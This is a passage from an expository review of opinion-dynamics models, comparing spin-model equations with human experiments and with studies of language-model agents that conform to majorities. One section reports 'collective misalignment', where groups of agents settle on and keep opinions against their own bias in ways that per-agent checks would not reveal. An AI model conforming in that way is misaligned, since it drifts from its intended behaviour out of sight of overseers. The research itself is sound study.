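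An electorate is large enough for these models, but its options are rarely symmetric, and symmetry matters most near a critical point. In a fully connected group at the critical point (β = 1), a bias of 0.01 produces a 65% majority, although an agent with that bias would choose yes only 50.5% of the time if the others were evenly split. Influence is not purely local either, because broadcasters and party leaders reach millions of people at once. A modeller would also have to show from data that an electorate is near a critical point, since it can't be brought to one the way a physicist brings a magnet there by adjusting the temperature.

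Sobkowicz also objects that simulated agents may need thousands of encounters each before the group settles, while people discuss most matters with a few others a few times. If so, a real population may never leave the early phase that modellers usually discard, in which the outcome still depends on starting conditions and chance.

Even in a large social network, long-range ties put most accounts within a few steps of one another, so patches of agreement can't grow much wider than the distance between neighbours. Hubs are a bigger problem because they can leave a network with no fixed critical point. If the share of agents with k contacts falls as k to the power −2.5 and every contact adds to an agent's pull, the conformity strength needed for a lasting majority falls towards zero as the network grows. Platforms where influence runs one way also lack the symmetry between agents that Ising's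 energy requires.

Details can matter even in models that meet most of the requirements. Psychologists have long debated whether personality or the situation governs behaviour, and Jędrzejewski and Sznajd-Weron describe two versions of the q-voter model, one built on each view. The versions give the same large-scale result if some agents defy the group, but they have different types of phase transition if some agents ignore it.

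In a calculation for a large, fully connected population, agents adopt the opinion of six randomly chosen others if the six are unanimous, but a fifth of all updates are coin tosses instead. Almost everyone starts at yes. If the same fifth of agents toss coins every time, about 90% of the population remains at yes, because the coin-tossers split evenly and nearly everyone else stays at yes. If every agent tosses a coin a fifth of the time, the population ends up evenly split, because agents who leave the majority rejoin it too slowly. Agents act independently equally often in both cases, so measuring only this rate in a survey would not be enough to predict the result.

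Some social data do show striking regularities. Schweitzer cites the time t between two messages from the same person, whose probability falls roughly as t^(−3/2) for letters, emails and online chats. He also lists the distribution of votes in proportional elections. But Jensen objects that such patterns are too easy to produce to explain much, and Schweitzer says that the physicists who found mechanisms for them did not claim to have captured the essence of social interaction. Universality remains a good reason to look for common behaviour across models, but the rules of each model still need to be tested.

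### The reasons behind an opinion

People may give the same answer for different reasons, which a spin or a single number doesn't record. Those differences can reverse the outcome of a discussion. Suppose three council members will approve a bridge only if they believe it is both safe and affordable.

| Member | Safe? | Affordable? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
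| C | no | yes | no |

If the members follow the majority on the final question, A gives in and the council unanimously rejects the bridge. If they discuss the two reasons separately and follow the majority on each, B accepts that the bridge is affordable, C accepts that it is safe, and all three approve it. A model that includes only the last column could not represent the second outcome.

Defenders can answer that many decisions are made without recording people's reasons anyway. A referendum counts only yes and no votes, and Starnini and colleagues point out that psychologists also use two-valued opinions in models of social response. This is a fair defence of recording a vote as yes or no, but a weaker defence of the update rule, because different things would change B's and C's minds.

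Modellers can also give each agent more than one opinion, as Sobkowicz recommends. Jędrzejewski and Sznajd-Weron describe versions that separate what people say in public from what they believe in private, as psychologists do when they distinguish compliance from conversion. A model of the council could track each reason separately, but it could not represent an argument nobody had thought of when the modeller listed the reasons. Starnini and colleagues acknowledge that traditional models have largely ignored opinions expressed as text, and suggest that language-model agents may change this.

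### Choosing company, looking ahead and making institutions

In the basic models, agents respond to network neighbours they did not choose. Sobkowicz objects that people often react to disagreement by ending contact, with neither side changing its mind. He says supporters of rival parties seldom try to convince one another and more often withdraw to be among people who agree with them.

Letting agents cut ties can greatly change the outcome, even in a small group. Suppose four agents stand in a line and hear only those next to them. The two on the left say yes and the two on the right say no. If they only copy their neighbours, they eventually agree. If instead half of all encounters between neighbours who disagree end with the tie being cut, the group has a 9/11 (about 82%) chance of splitting permanently.

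This objection has led to better models. Sobkowicz already knew of two 2006 papers on models with changing ties, and Starnini and colleagues now devote a section to models in which opinions and networks change together.

The economic version of the Glauber rule covers incentives but not foresight, which is harder to include. Schweitzer stresses that people respond to incentives, learn from experience and change the system they live in. A voter may abandon a favourite candidate who has no chance of winning, and a published forecast may change how people vote.

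Jensen goes further and questions the physicists' practice of starting with separate individuals who have fixed characteristics and then adding interactions. This works for atoms because changing an atom's identity takes far more energy than a chemical reaction supplies. People have no comparably stable core, and much of what they believe and want comes from their dealings with others. He describes his own vocal ensemble, which has twelve singers and no leader. The singers have different tastes and ideas about what the group should be, but they argue until they agree on an interpretation and write it on the score. The agents in most models can't do anything similar, because they have no way to discuss how the group works or to make new rules for it.

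He also objects to the search for a single essential mechanism, since social causes often work only in combination. A strike may begin when a firm introduces new technology while wages stagnate, or when it abolishes overtime and outsources work, though none of these four would cause a strike alone. The Glauber rule adds up the influences on an agent, but some other rules combine them. Under the q-voter rule, for example, several neighbours must agree before they can influence an agent. But every added mechanism gives researchers more to test, and Sobkowicz warns that a sufficiently complicated model is as hard to understand as the society it describes.

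### An average in a newspaper

A public dispute in 2026 concerned an assumed update rule. On 28 March the Financial Times published a column by John Burn-Murdoch titled "Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite". Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) quotes its main argument that TikTok and the printing press amplified radical voices, while radio and television favoured elites and experts, and that chatbots are probably more like radio and television. The column drew evidence from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans.

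A week later, UnHerd (2026) published a critique by James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist. According to Rosen-Birch, Burn-Murdoch had language models play the part of users and discuss politics with the main chatbots. He told half of these simulated users what to believe, on the basis of survey data. He then calculated each user's new opinion as

new opinion = 0.8 × initial opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's response.

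This is a single step of the averaging rule from the previous section. Rosen-Birch calls the weight arbitrary. Burn-Murdoch had cited a persuasion study in *Science*, but the language models in that study were instructed to persuade the people they talked to. The study did not show that every user moves 20% of the way towards whatever a chatbot seems to prefer. Rosen-Birch also points out that chatbots tend to agree with their users.

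The result depends on how much weight users give the chatbot and how much its responses vary with their opinions. If the chatbot gave everybody the same response, a 20% weight would shrink the spread of opinions by 20%, and a 5% weight would shrink it by 5%. If each response lay halfway between a common position and the user's own, a 20% weight would shrink the spread by 10%. If the chatbot repeated each user's opinion, no opinions would change. The rule also doesn't account for users who react against what they read.

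The rule also doesn't specify what happens after several conversations. If users average their latest opinion with the same response each time, ten conversations reduce the spread by 89%. If they keep returning to their initial opinion, as in Friedkin and Johnsen's model, the reduction stays at 20%.

Using simulated people raises a separate doubt. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) tested how well 18 language models could predict people's answers in the same survey. Performance varied widely between models, predictions were weak for population subgroups, and small changes in prompt wording caused severe problems.

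Kotran (2026) also defends the column's thesis, but without relying on its calculation. In *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, he argues that AI companies build chatbots above all for businesses such as law firms and banks, which need accurate answers, while social media rewards whatever holds attention. He concludes that people who ask a chatbot instead of scrolling a feed should get better information. He cites a survey in which a quarter of American adults used chatbots daily, but answers the question in his title with "Definitely maybe". William Brady and Eli Finkel, who have studied polarisation for years, take the opposite view in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*.

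Kotran's argument is about what people read and does not establish how much it changes their opinions. The column used an assumed number for that change. Rosen-Birch's critique is strong enough to justify disregarding the estimated size of the effect, but it does not show that chatbots leave opinions unchanged or polarise them.

### Control in the laboratory

Jensen's last argument is that simple models succeed in physics because physicists purify materials, isolate them and hold conditions steady until the theory fits. He compares this to taming a tiger for the circus. A model of society would need people to be controlled in a similar way. He fears that governments and companies may do this, and cites China's social credit system, which rewards and punishes behaviour, as an example.

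Stauffer agrees that "people are not atoms" but replies that large numbers can make up for a lack of control. Nobody can predict one coin toss, but a thousand tosses will give about 500 heads. Life insurers likewise make reliable forecasts for large groups without controlling how anyone lives.

This defence works best when people act independently, but opinion dynamics is about cases where they don't. A thousand coin tosses seldom give fewer than 470 heads or more than 530. But in a voter model with a thousand ordinary agents and one stubborn agent on each side, every split between the two opinions is equally likely. Stauffer himself warns that the law of large numbers fails when debts tie banks and governments so closely that they act as a single unit.

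A better reply to Jensen comes from models that work outside the laboratory. Schweitzer cites models of pedestrians and of epidemics that spread through air travel, both calibrated with data. Stauffer mentions a simulation in which a column in front of an exit speeds up an evacuation. These successes show that prediction does not always require controlling people. But people in a doorway or on scheduled flights have fewer options than someone deciding what to believe, so these successes give only limited support to models of opinion.

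Experiments on volunteers give researchers more control, but only briefly and over a narrow choice. Language-model agents are much closer to the controlled objects of physics, because a researcher can give thousands of them the same prompt, erase their memory after every answer and decide exactly which opinions each one sees. Spin equations could therefore describe these agents well even if Jensen is right about people.

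## The claim that AI agents follow spin-model equations

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, points out that researchers can also rerun the history of a whole group of language-model agents with one variable changed, which nobody can do with a human society.

Language models have the clearest advantage over human subjects when a researcher wants to measure an update rule. To learn how often someone follows majorities of different sizes, a psychologist would have to ask the same person the same question dozens of times, and the person would remember the earlier rounds. A language model without memory can answer thousands of times, with the group split 25 to 24 in some rounds and 30 to 19 in others. From the answers, the researcher can estimate the curve P(m), the probability that an agent chooses the first option when the mean opinion is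 m.

If all the agents run on the same model and each sees everyone else's choice, this curve is enough to predict the group. Because the names are random and the list is shuffled, an agent can respond only to the number of agents on each side, so the curve gives the probability of every next step and therefore of every outcome. The mean-field approximation is then almost exact. The only unknown is the curve's shape, which would be a straight line under copying and an S-shaped tanh function under the Glauber rule.

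### Choosing between two letters

De Marzo and colleagues measured the curve for ten models in the experiment described in the first section, where agents choose between two arbitrary letters. According to AlphaGalileo, the published version is titled *AI agents can coordinate via majority following beyond human scale*. The prompt called the other agents "friends" but did not tell the agent to agree with anyone. Before each answer, the program swapped the two letters' meanings half the time so that a preference for one letter would not favor either side. Swapping could not cancel a preference as strong as the one for "Yes" over "No".

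With the neutral letters, the answers of nine models roughly followed

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)],

which is the Glauber rule without bias. Only the conformity strength β differed between them. At β = 2, for example, an agent that sees a 60% majority joins it 69% of the time, compared with 60% under copying. The tenth model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, went slightly against small majorities. De Marzo's statement that every model obeys "the same mathematical law", quoted in ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, passes over this exception.

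De Marzo and colleagues tested whether a low β could reflect an inability to count by asking models for the more frequent letter in a sequence. When the sequence had 501 letters and neither letter made up more than 60% of it, a slightly later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 75%. Yet GPT-4 Turbo followed majorities far more strongly than GPT-3.5 Turbo in the group experiment. The models therefore differ more in how strongly they follow a majority than in how well they can identify one.

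### The largest group that can agree

Two values of β determine what a group does. Below β = 1, as the section on Glauber dynamics showed, a large group has no lasting majority. Above it, a majority forms but may never become unanimous, because each agent still dissents now and then. In a nearly unanimous group, an agent dissents with probability of about e^(−2β), so N agents produce about N e^(−2β) dissenters at a time. This number falls to one when

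β = ½ ln N,

which is also the threshold that De Marzo and colleagues derive from the size of the fluctuations around the long-run majority. It is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Above the threshold, the time to reach unanimity grows only as the logarithm of N. Below it, unanimity requires a rare coincidence, and the wait grows exponentially.

For most models, β fell as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues define the critical group size as the size at which the falling β meets the rising threshold. They ran 20 groups of 50 agents for each of five models, and each group had time for about ten updates per agent. The following table shows their main results.

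| Model and version | Groups of 50 | Critical group size |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | never unanimous | weak conformity even at 20 agents |
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | never unanimous | weak conformity even at 20 agents |
| Llama 3 70B, April 2024 | large majorities, but not unanimous in time | about 30 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | not among the five | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | always unanimous | about 1,000 |
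| Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | always unanimous | not measured, because of cost |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | not among the five | above 1,000, the largest size tested |

The remaining three models were GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Critical group size rose roughly exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The evidence is thinnest for the largest groups, since the agreement times for GPT-4 Turbo include only three runs with 500 agents and one with 1,000. All ten models date from 2023 or the first half of 2024, so the table is weak evidence of how current models behave.

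A group well above its critical size can still be almost unanimous, although the term "critical group size" suggests that larger groups fall apart. If β stayed at 3, the formula would put the limit at about 400 agents, yet a group of 1,000 would contain only two or three dissenters at a time. Unless a single dissenter could spoil the outcome, that group has agreed for many purposes. When a model's β drops below 1 in large groups, those groups lose their majority as well as unanimity. De Marzo and colleagues do show 150 agents running on Llama 3 70B breaking up, over ten rounds, into smaller groups that hold together, but the program divided them. Whenever a group failed to become unanimous in time, the program separated the two sides and ran the procedure again on each.

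The study's title compares AI agents with people, but the comparison is weak because it relies on Dunbar's number, an estimate of how many relationships one person can maintain (usually 150 to 200), and no one tested people on the letter task. A thousand people who could see a running tally of two letters, and had no reason to prefer either, might also settle on one. ScienceAlert adds that people coordinate through relationships, language, institutions and shared goals, none of which the agents had.

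### Majorities that oppose the agents' own bias

In a study of May 2026, De Marzo and colleagues replaced the neutral letters with subjects on which models have leanings. They used 100 pairs of opinions, from "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels" to "pizza" and "pasta", and nine models released between mid-2024 and August 2025: Llama 3.1 8B, two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini. They turned off step-by-step reasoning in the models that offered it, or set it to the minimum. This time they kept the bias and measured it. For almost all combinations of model and subject, the answers fitted

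P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))],

which is the Glauber rule with its bias term. Models from different companies tended to lean in the same directions.

Under this rule, a majority can withstand a bias against it only up to a limit, which is derived in the section on Glauber dynamics. A pair of opinions is metastable for a model if the measured bias is below that limit. More than 60% of the pairs were metastable for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. Smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B had fewer metastable pairs because they conformed less.

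These shares come from a formula for very large groups, and the researchers checked them with groups of 50. For each model they picked 20 pairs at random and ran ten groups on each, with 95% of the agents initially opposed to the bias. The opposed majority usually persisted on one side of the calculated limit, while on the other side the group returned to the opinion its members were biased towards. This is stronger evidence for the equation than a good fit to P(m), because two numbers estimated from individual answers predicted where whole groups would end up.

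Gemma 3 27B shows the effect on the pair "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly split always settled on self-identification. When 70% to 80% of a group started on biological classification, some runs ended on each option, and when 90% did, nearly all runs stayed with biological classification. On renewable energy and fossil fuels, Gemma always ended with renewable energy, whatever the starting majority. Llama 3.1 8B always returned to self-identification on the first pair, so the outcome depends on both the model and the subject.

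De Marzo and colleagues call an opposed majority "misaligned", a word that usually describes AI systems acting against human values. Here it means only that the group holds the opinion it would not have reached from an even start, such as favoring pasta when its model prefers pizza. The measured bias also does not show that safety training instilled the preferred opinion. The result would be worrying if the preference were a safeguard, such as a refusal to help with something harmful, but none of the 100 pairs tested such a refusal.

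A group starting from an even split does not normally end up opposed to its bias, so the researchers created an opposed majority by adding stubborn agents for a time and then removing them. On a metastable subject, the other agents kept the new opinion after the stubborn ones had gone. On a subject outside the metastable region, they returned to their old one. This dependence on the past, which physicists call hysteresis, occurred even though no agent had any memory. Checking the agents one at a time afterwards would reveal nothing unusual. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) also studies how groups depart from their members' bias, and De Marzo and colleagues cite the paper's finding that interaction can amplify, suppress or even reverse that bias.

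The second study also complicates the idea of a critical group size. In three models tested with 20 to 500 agents, the bias shrank as the group grew, but β stayed level or rose slightly, whereas it had fallen for most models in the letter experiment. The two studies used different models, prompts and subjects, so the cause of the discrepancy is unclear. If β no longer falls in newer models, larger groups will agree more easily than the first study implied, and more easily remain stuck on an opinion that their members would not otherwise choose.

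### Agents that write to one another

Fully connected groups of identical agents are the easiest case for a spin model. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case, in which agents differ, exchange written arguments and hear from only some of the others. They ran 9,600 groups of 32 agents for eight rounds, using GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 3n E4B, Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each group considered either a mathematics problem with two possible answers or a political statement to accept or reject. In the mathematics groups, each agent had seen the worked solution to a different problem. In the political groups, each agent played a person described in a short profile.

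In every round, the program asked each agent for its answer five times and took the majority as the agent's position. The agent then wrote two sentences supporting that position, which the program sent to the agent's neighbours. All agents updated at the same time and saw only the latest messages. Each tie between two agents was friendly or unfriendly, and the prompt grouped incoming messages accordingly, under headings that described the senders as sources the agent tends to agree or disagree with.

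The fitted rule is

P(yes) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), with x = (β₀ + β⁺)F + (β₀ − β⁻)U + g.

F is the sum of the friendly neighbours' positions, coded as +1 or −1, and U is the same sum for the unfriendly neighbours. Every tie exerts a pull β₀; a friendly tie adds β⁺ to this pull, and an unfriendly tie subtracts β⁻ from it. The last term, g, is the agent's own bias, which El and colleagues estimate from a numerical summary of the agent's profile and the question. The formula is the Glauber rule in the form economists derive from noisy choice, with separate strengths for friendly and unfriendly ties.

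El and colleagues fitted the rule to half the questions and tested it on the other half. Agents seldom changed their positions, so a forecast of no change would usually be right. To correct for this, El and colleagues averaged the accuracy over four cases: staying at yes, staying at no, switching to yes and switching to no. Always forecasting no change scores 50% on this measure for a single round. The table gives the range of scores across the four models and both kinds of question, for new questions on new random networks.

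| Forecast | Next round | All eight rounds from the start |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | 53–65% |
| Own bias only, no influence | 45–60% | 45–60% |
| Own bias and the group's average, ignoring the network | 54–73% | 56–68% |
| Fitted rule with separate ties | 75–86% | 61–77% |

The fitted rule is clearly best at predicting the next round, but its lead shrinks when it forecasts all eight rounds from the initial positions. On mathematics, it scored 68.4% for Gemma and 60.8% for Llama, while the forecast that ignored the network scored 68.3% and 60.5%, so knowing the connections added almost nothing. It helped a good deal with GPT-4o-mini on political statements, where the fitted rule scored 77% and the forecast without the network scored 57%.

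The rule also worked on kinds of network it had not been fitted to. For GPT-4o-mini, El and colleagues took the values fitted on random networks and applied them to square and triangular grids and to networks with a simpler pattern of ties. Accuracy was 85% to 98% for the next round and 60% to 89% for the whole run. This is good evidence that the rule describes how agents respond to their neighbours, rather than just how one set of networks behaved. The grids had only friendly ties, so they provided no test of unfriendly ones. A further experiment used 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model released in July 2026, and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The rule's accuracy was about 80% for the next round and nearly 70% for the whole run. This is the most direct evidence that newer models follow similar equations.

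Four runs of the same group with the same questions and ties often ended differently, so even an accurate rule cannot forecast a particular group very far. The rule was better at predicting what proportion of groups would behave in a given way. El and colleagues sorted groups into five types, such as those that kept their initial majority and those that reversed it. The simulated share of each type differed from the real share by about 3 percentage points on average for mathematics and 5 for politics.

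They draw three findings from the fitted values. First, the groups conform strongly enough to leave a state of indecision. The researchers ran the fitted rule at 41 levels of noise and found that every combination of model and question type was, on average, on the ordered side of the transition. This matches the agents' behavior, since the five answers each agent gave in a round were often mixed at the start and became more consistent later. The choice of questions contributed to this pattern. El and colleagues kept the questions on which a model's repeated answers varied most, because interaction would have nothing to change if agents started out certain. The results therefore show what happens when agents are undecided, but not how often agents are undecided.

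Second, friendly ties are stronger than unfriendly ones, which favours consensus over a split into two camps. Agents predictably sided with friends, since the prompt strongly implied that they should, but the unfriendly label had surprisingly little effect. The total weight on a friendly neighbour, β₀ + β⁺, ranged from about 1 to 3. The weight on an unfriendly neighbour, β₀ − β⁻, was positive in six of the eight combinations of model and question type, so agents mostly moved slightly towards the sources they supposedly disagreed with. Only GPT-4o-mini on political statements clearly moved away. The finding may depend on the wording of the label, since a prompt that called these sources liars might have produced real repulsion and lasting camps.

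Third, neighbours who hold the correct answer to a mathematics problem pull harder than those who hold the wrong one, by 11% to 17% on friendly ties. (Whether groups become more accurate is a matter for a later section.) The natural reading is that correct messages are more persuasive, but the formula has another. Let y be the correct answer, coded +1 or −1, and let correct and wrong neighbours pull with strengths T and F. The pull of a neighbour with position s is then

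½(T + F)s + ½(T − F)y.

The first term is an equal pull from every neighbour, whether that neighbour is right or wrong. The second is a constant push towards the correct answer, whatever the neighbour says. The same fit would therefore result if all neighbours were equally persuasive and the agents leaned towards the correct answer on their own more than the estimated g allows for. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could hold the neighbours' answers fixed and vary only the quality of their arguments.

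### Small debates at low sampling temperature

Debates among language models usually involve a handful of agents, too few for a sharp transition. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, studied two practical tasks with groups of this size. In one, ten agents running on GPT-4.1 Nano built share portfolios. In the other, six agents judged which of two answers was better, one written by GPT-3.5 and the other by GPT-4. The six judges all ran on GPT-3.5 or all on GPT-4. In both tasks, the agents first decided separately and then read one another's responses over seven rounds.

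Okawa varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, between 0 and 1.5. At 0.1, a moderate initial preference for American shares became common to the whole group within a round or two. The judges likewise converged on favouring answers from their own model. At temperatures of 0.8 and above, the groups resisted their initial bias better. Below about 0.5, the consensus hurt performance, as the portfolios earned less and the judges agreed less often with human ratings.

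To explain this, Okawa uses a spin model in which sampling temperature T is the noise:

m(t+1) = tanh[(Jm(t) + h)/T].

J measures conformity and h measures the agents' bias. When T falls below J, even a slight bias grows into a strong majority. The model predicts that this change is gradual in groups of three to ten agents, and Okawa's controlled experiments found that it was. Mixing different kinds of agents made the change even more gradual and so helped prevent a biased consensus, which designers could try as a remedy.

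The portfolio task shows biased agreement in a setting close to real use, but a portfolio is not a yes-or-no choice, and the increase in American shares does not by itself confirm the equation. Equating noise with sampling temperature also conflicts with the letter experiment, in which De Marzo and colleagues found practically the same curve at temperatures of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. A later section discusses what sampling temperature changes and whether agents at low temperature agree because they influence one another.

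### What two options and one prompt can establish

When there are only two possible answers, any steady tendency to follow majorities produces a rising curve, usually S-shaped, and tanh is only one candidate. The cumulative normal curve, which statisticians often use for the same purpose, can be scaled to stay within one percentage point of the tanh curve everywhere. A probability estimated from 200 answers has a standard error of up to 3.5 points, far too large to distinguish the two curves. The measurements therefore support a curve of this general shape, with a measured steepness, more than a particular law of physics.

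The choice between a tanh formula and a normal curve hardly matters for most predictions, but critical group size depends on the end of the curve, where agents almost never dissent. At the threshold for 1,000 agents, the tanh formula implies that an agent defies a unanimous group about once in a thousand answers. A normal curve that matches it in the middle implies about once in 40,000, so a group following the normal curve could be far larger and still agree. To measure such a low rate, a researcher would have to query the model many thousands of times with the group nearly unanimous, instead of extrapolating from closer splits.

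Giving agents more choices can also change the outcome. In *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, agents write reasons for their political opinions, decide whom to contact and try to persuade them, and polarisation can result. The fully connected spin model cannot produce polarisation, because above the critical conformity strength one side ends up with a large majority. El and colleagues let their agents write arguments, but the fitted rule does not use the text, which they name as its main limitation.

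The predictions also risk being circular, because researchers fitted the parameters to the same kind of data that they predicted. In the two studies by De Marzo and colleagues, the full measured curve would have to predict the group correctly, since agents had nothing else to respond to. The real test was whether one or two numbers could replace the full curve, and the experiments with opposed majorities suggest that they can. El and colleagues ran a harder test by predicting results for questions and networks left out of the fitting, but they fitted each model separately and kept the prompt format the same.

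Changing a prompt's wording can change the rule an agent follows. In the letter experiment, two of five prompts gave Llama 3 70B a very different curve that tanh described poorly. In the May 2026 study, De Marzo and colleagues found the same shape for all five wordings they tried, but β and h changed enough to move some subjects across the metastable limit. Conformity strength therefore depends on both the model and its prompt, so an engineer could not rely on a published value of β for another system.

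The absence of memory is the most serious restriction, because the case for spin models depends on it. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, quotes De Marzo's defence that the minimal design of the letter experiment measures "conformity in its purest form" and that goals or rewards should make coordination easier. The point about goals is plausible when all the agents share them, but the experiment did not test it, and the defence does not cover memory. An agent that keeps a record of earlier rounds may stick to its first answer, or discount a neighbour who keeps changing sides. Its next choice then depends on the whole history of the discussion. A group of 50 has only 51 possible splits, and a researcher can query a model at every one of them. Over ten rounds, there are more than 10¹⁷ possible sequences of splits, so the researcher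 can sample only a few, as with people.

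## How people influence one another, and why they stay divided

Most experiments on human update rules compare each person's answers before and after hearing from someone else. They tend to use factual questions that people can only guess at, which keeps emotion out of the answers but leaves open whether the results hold for opinions people care about.

### Keeping, compromising and adopting

Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013), in *Social influence and the collective dynamics of opinion formation*, asked 59 people 15 general-knowledge questions and had them rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 6. Each participant then saw another participant's answer and confidence, and could revise their own. Chacoma and Zanette (2015), in *Opinion Formation by Social Influence*, ran a variant with 85 Argentine students and 20 questions. They showed the students answers that a computer had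 generated at random, within 20% of the truth. For half the questions, they presented the computer's answer as one earlier participant's, with a stated confidence, and for the other half as the average of a group.

| Experiment and source of the second answer | Kept own answer | Compromised | Adopted the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moussaïd and colleagues, one person | 53% | 43% | 4% |
| Chacoma and Zanette, one person | 61% | 25% | 14% |
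| Chacoma and Zanette, group average | 53% | 38% | 9% |

People who compromised moved 40% of the way on average in the first experiment and about 60% in the second. Across all answers, the average move was 21% in the first and around 30% in the second. An averaging model with these weights would predict the mean revision correctly, even though more than half the answers did not move. Pure copying describes even fewer of the answers. According to Starnini and colleagues, Vande Kerckhove and co-workers found a similar mixture in 2016, and their model successfully predicted how opinions evolved.

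The majority who don't change their opinions can permanently prevent a group from reaching consensus if they are the same people every time. Such people are called stubborn agents, and a few on each side can be enough. If everyone instead ignores others at random half the time, the group still reaches agreement, but more slowly.

Confidence explains part of the difference. In both experiments, people who were more confident than the other person mostly kept their answers. On the curves Chacoma and Zanette fitted to this relationship, someone exactly as confident as the other person keeps their answer about two thirds of the time and adopts the other's 8% of the time. On the same curves, someone with no confidence who meets someone completely confident keeps their answer only 10% of the time and adopts the other's 62%.

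Experiments give conflicting results on whether influence depends on the distance between people's answers, as bounded-confidence models assume. Moussaïd and colleagues found that people whose answers were within 30% of each other usually kept them and often became more confident. Influence was strongest when the other answer differed by 30% to 110% of the participant's own, and weaker beyond that. Chacoma and Zanette found that distance made almost no difference to whether people kept their own answer, compromised or adopted the other person's.

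The designs may explain this. In the second experiment, every answer participants saw was nearly right, so a large distance meant the participant was badly wrong. In the first, the other person's answer could be absurd, and then it was sensible to ignore it. Moussaïd and colleagues also measured distance as a share of the participant's own answer. A positive answer below the participant's own is always less than 100% away on that measure, so the "far" cases were all answers more than twice the participant's own. Neither experiment supports a sharp confidence bound. Even in the "far" cases, most people compromised when the other person was markedly more confident.

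Moussaïd and colleagues then simulated 52 people who met in random pairs for 300 rounds and followed the rules inferred from the experiment. Most converged on similar opinions, but the final opinion had no significant correlation with the initial average. A cluster of unsure people who happened to agree could bring the others to their opinion, and so could a few very confident people. Highly confident people had to make up about 15% of the group to counteract a large, unsure majority. These results assume that people apply the same rules in the three-hundredth encounter as in the first, which nobody had tested.

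### Responding to several people at once

A person who sees one other answer can only move towards it, away from it or not at all. When people see several answers, it is easier to tell whether they are averaging them or following the crowd. If five people estimate 0 and five estimate 100, someone who averages chooses 50, while someone who follows the crowd chooses 0 or 100.

*Conformity to popular, not average, opinions* (Denton, Feldman and Johannemann, 2026) compares these two kinds of rule using data from earlier online experiments with 719 and 702 participants. Participants estimated the correlation in a scatter plot, a number between 0 and 1. Most then saw up to three other people's estimates and could revise their own. The table gives two of the cases. Its averaging column assumes that participants count their own estimate twice.

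| Own estimate | Estimates seen | Averaging predicts | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 0.14, 0.30, 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 0.14 | 0.05, 0.35, 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

The first participant behaved as if averaging the estimates. The second stayed near the two lowest estimates, which were close together, and disregarded the others. Under Denton and colleagues' rule, a person picks one of the available estimates, including their own, and adopts it with a small error. They are more likely to pick an estimate whose nearest neighbours are close to it.

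Denton and colleagues fitted both rules to the odd-numbered rounds and tested them on about 10,000 revisions from the even-numbered ones. On the standard measure of fit, the cluster rule did better in all five experimental conditions. It has a built-in advantage because it allows for people who keep their own estimate, while averaging predicts that nearly everybody moves a little. But it still did better after they removed unrevised answers, and after they removed participants who seldom revised by much. When they judged the rules by median performance, the ranking was less clear.

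In a divided group, averaging draws people into the empty middle, whereas the cluster rule leads them to join a camp. In simulations with 100 agents, opinions stayed more spread out under the cluster rule, and the group's average often drifted towards one end sooner. The rule also allows someone to give up their estimate because several others agree on a very different one, which bounded confidence excludes.

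For yes-or-no choices, the voter model left open whether people respond in exact proportion to the share who disagree. Starnini and colleagues report that this has long been disputed. If the response follows that share raised to a power α, α is below 1 in some experiments, which gives small minorities extra influence, and above 1 in others, which favours majorities. The experiments with α below 1 usually involve people with no strong opinion beforehand, and those with α above 1 usually involve people who already have one. One analysis found a preference for majorities that was hard to distinguish from a proportional response. There may be no single exponent, since the same person's α could be below 1 on an unfamiliar matter and above 1 on a familiar one.

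### Averaging or reasoning

When someone hears the same news from three friends, all three may have got it from one source. A Bayesian agent, who updates beliefs by the rules of probability, allows for this and discounts the repetition, but DeGroot's agent does not. In *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020) tested which agent better describes people, using 665 Indian villagers and 350 university students in Mexico City. They placed participants in networks of seven and gave each a private, possibly misleading hint about which of two states was true. Participants made a first guess, then over several rounds saw their neighbours' guesses and guessed again. Because they saw only guesses, DeGroot's averaging rule amounts to following the majority.

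Bayesian updating and majority following lead to different guesses in certain network positions. If you hear everyone your neighbour B hears, B's later guesses contain nothing new to you. A Bayesian would therefore ignore any change in them, while a majority follower would count B's vote again. Chandrasekhar and colleagues counted how often participants departed from Bayesian behaviour in four such situations.

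| Departure from Bayesian behaviour | Indian villagers | Mexican students |
|---|---|---|
| Sticking to a wrong guess on which a close-knit subgroup had agreed | 95% | 30% |
| Failing to copy a neighbour who sees everything the participant sees | 83% | 55% |
| Responding to neighbours after learning what most of the hints said | 95% | 60% |
| Responding to a neighbour who has no additional information | 93% | 61% |

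The second row is less certain than the others. *A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2024) showed that copying is optimal only under stricter conditions than Chandrasekhar and colleagues had stated, so some participants who did not copy may have been reasoning correctly.

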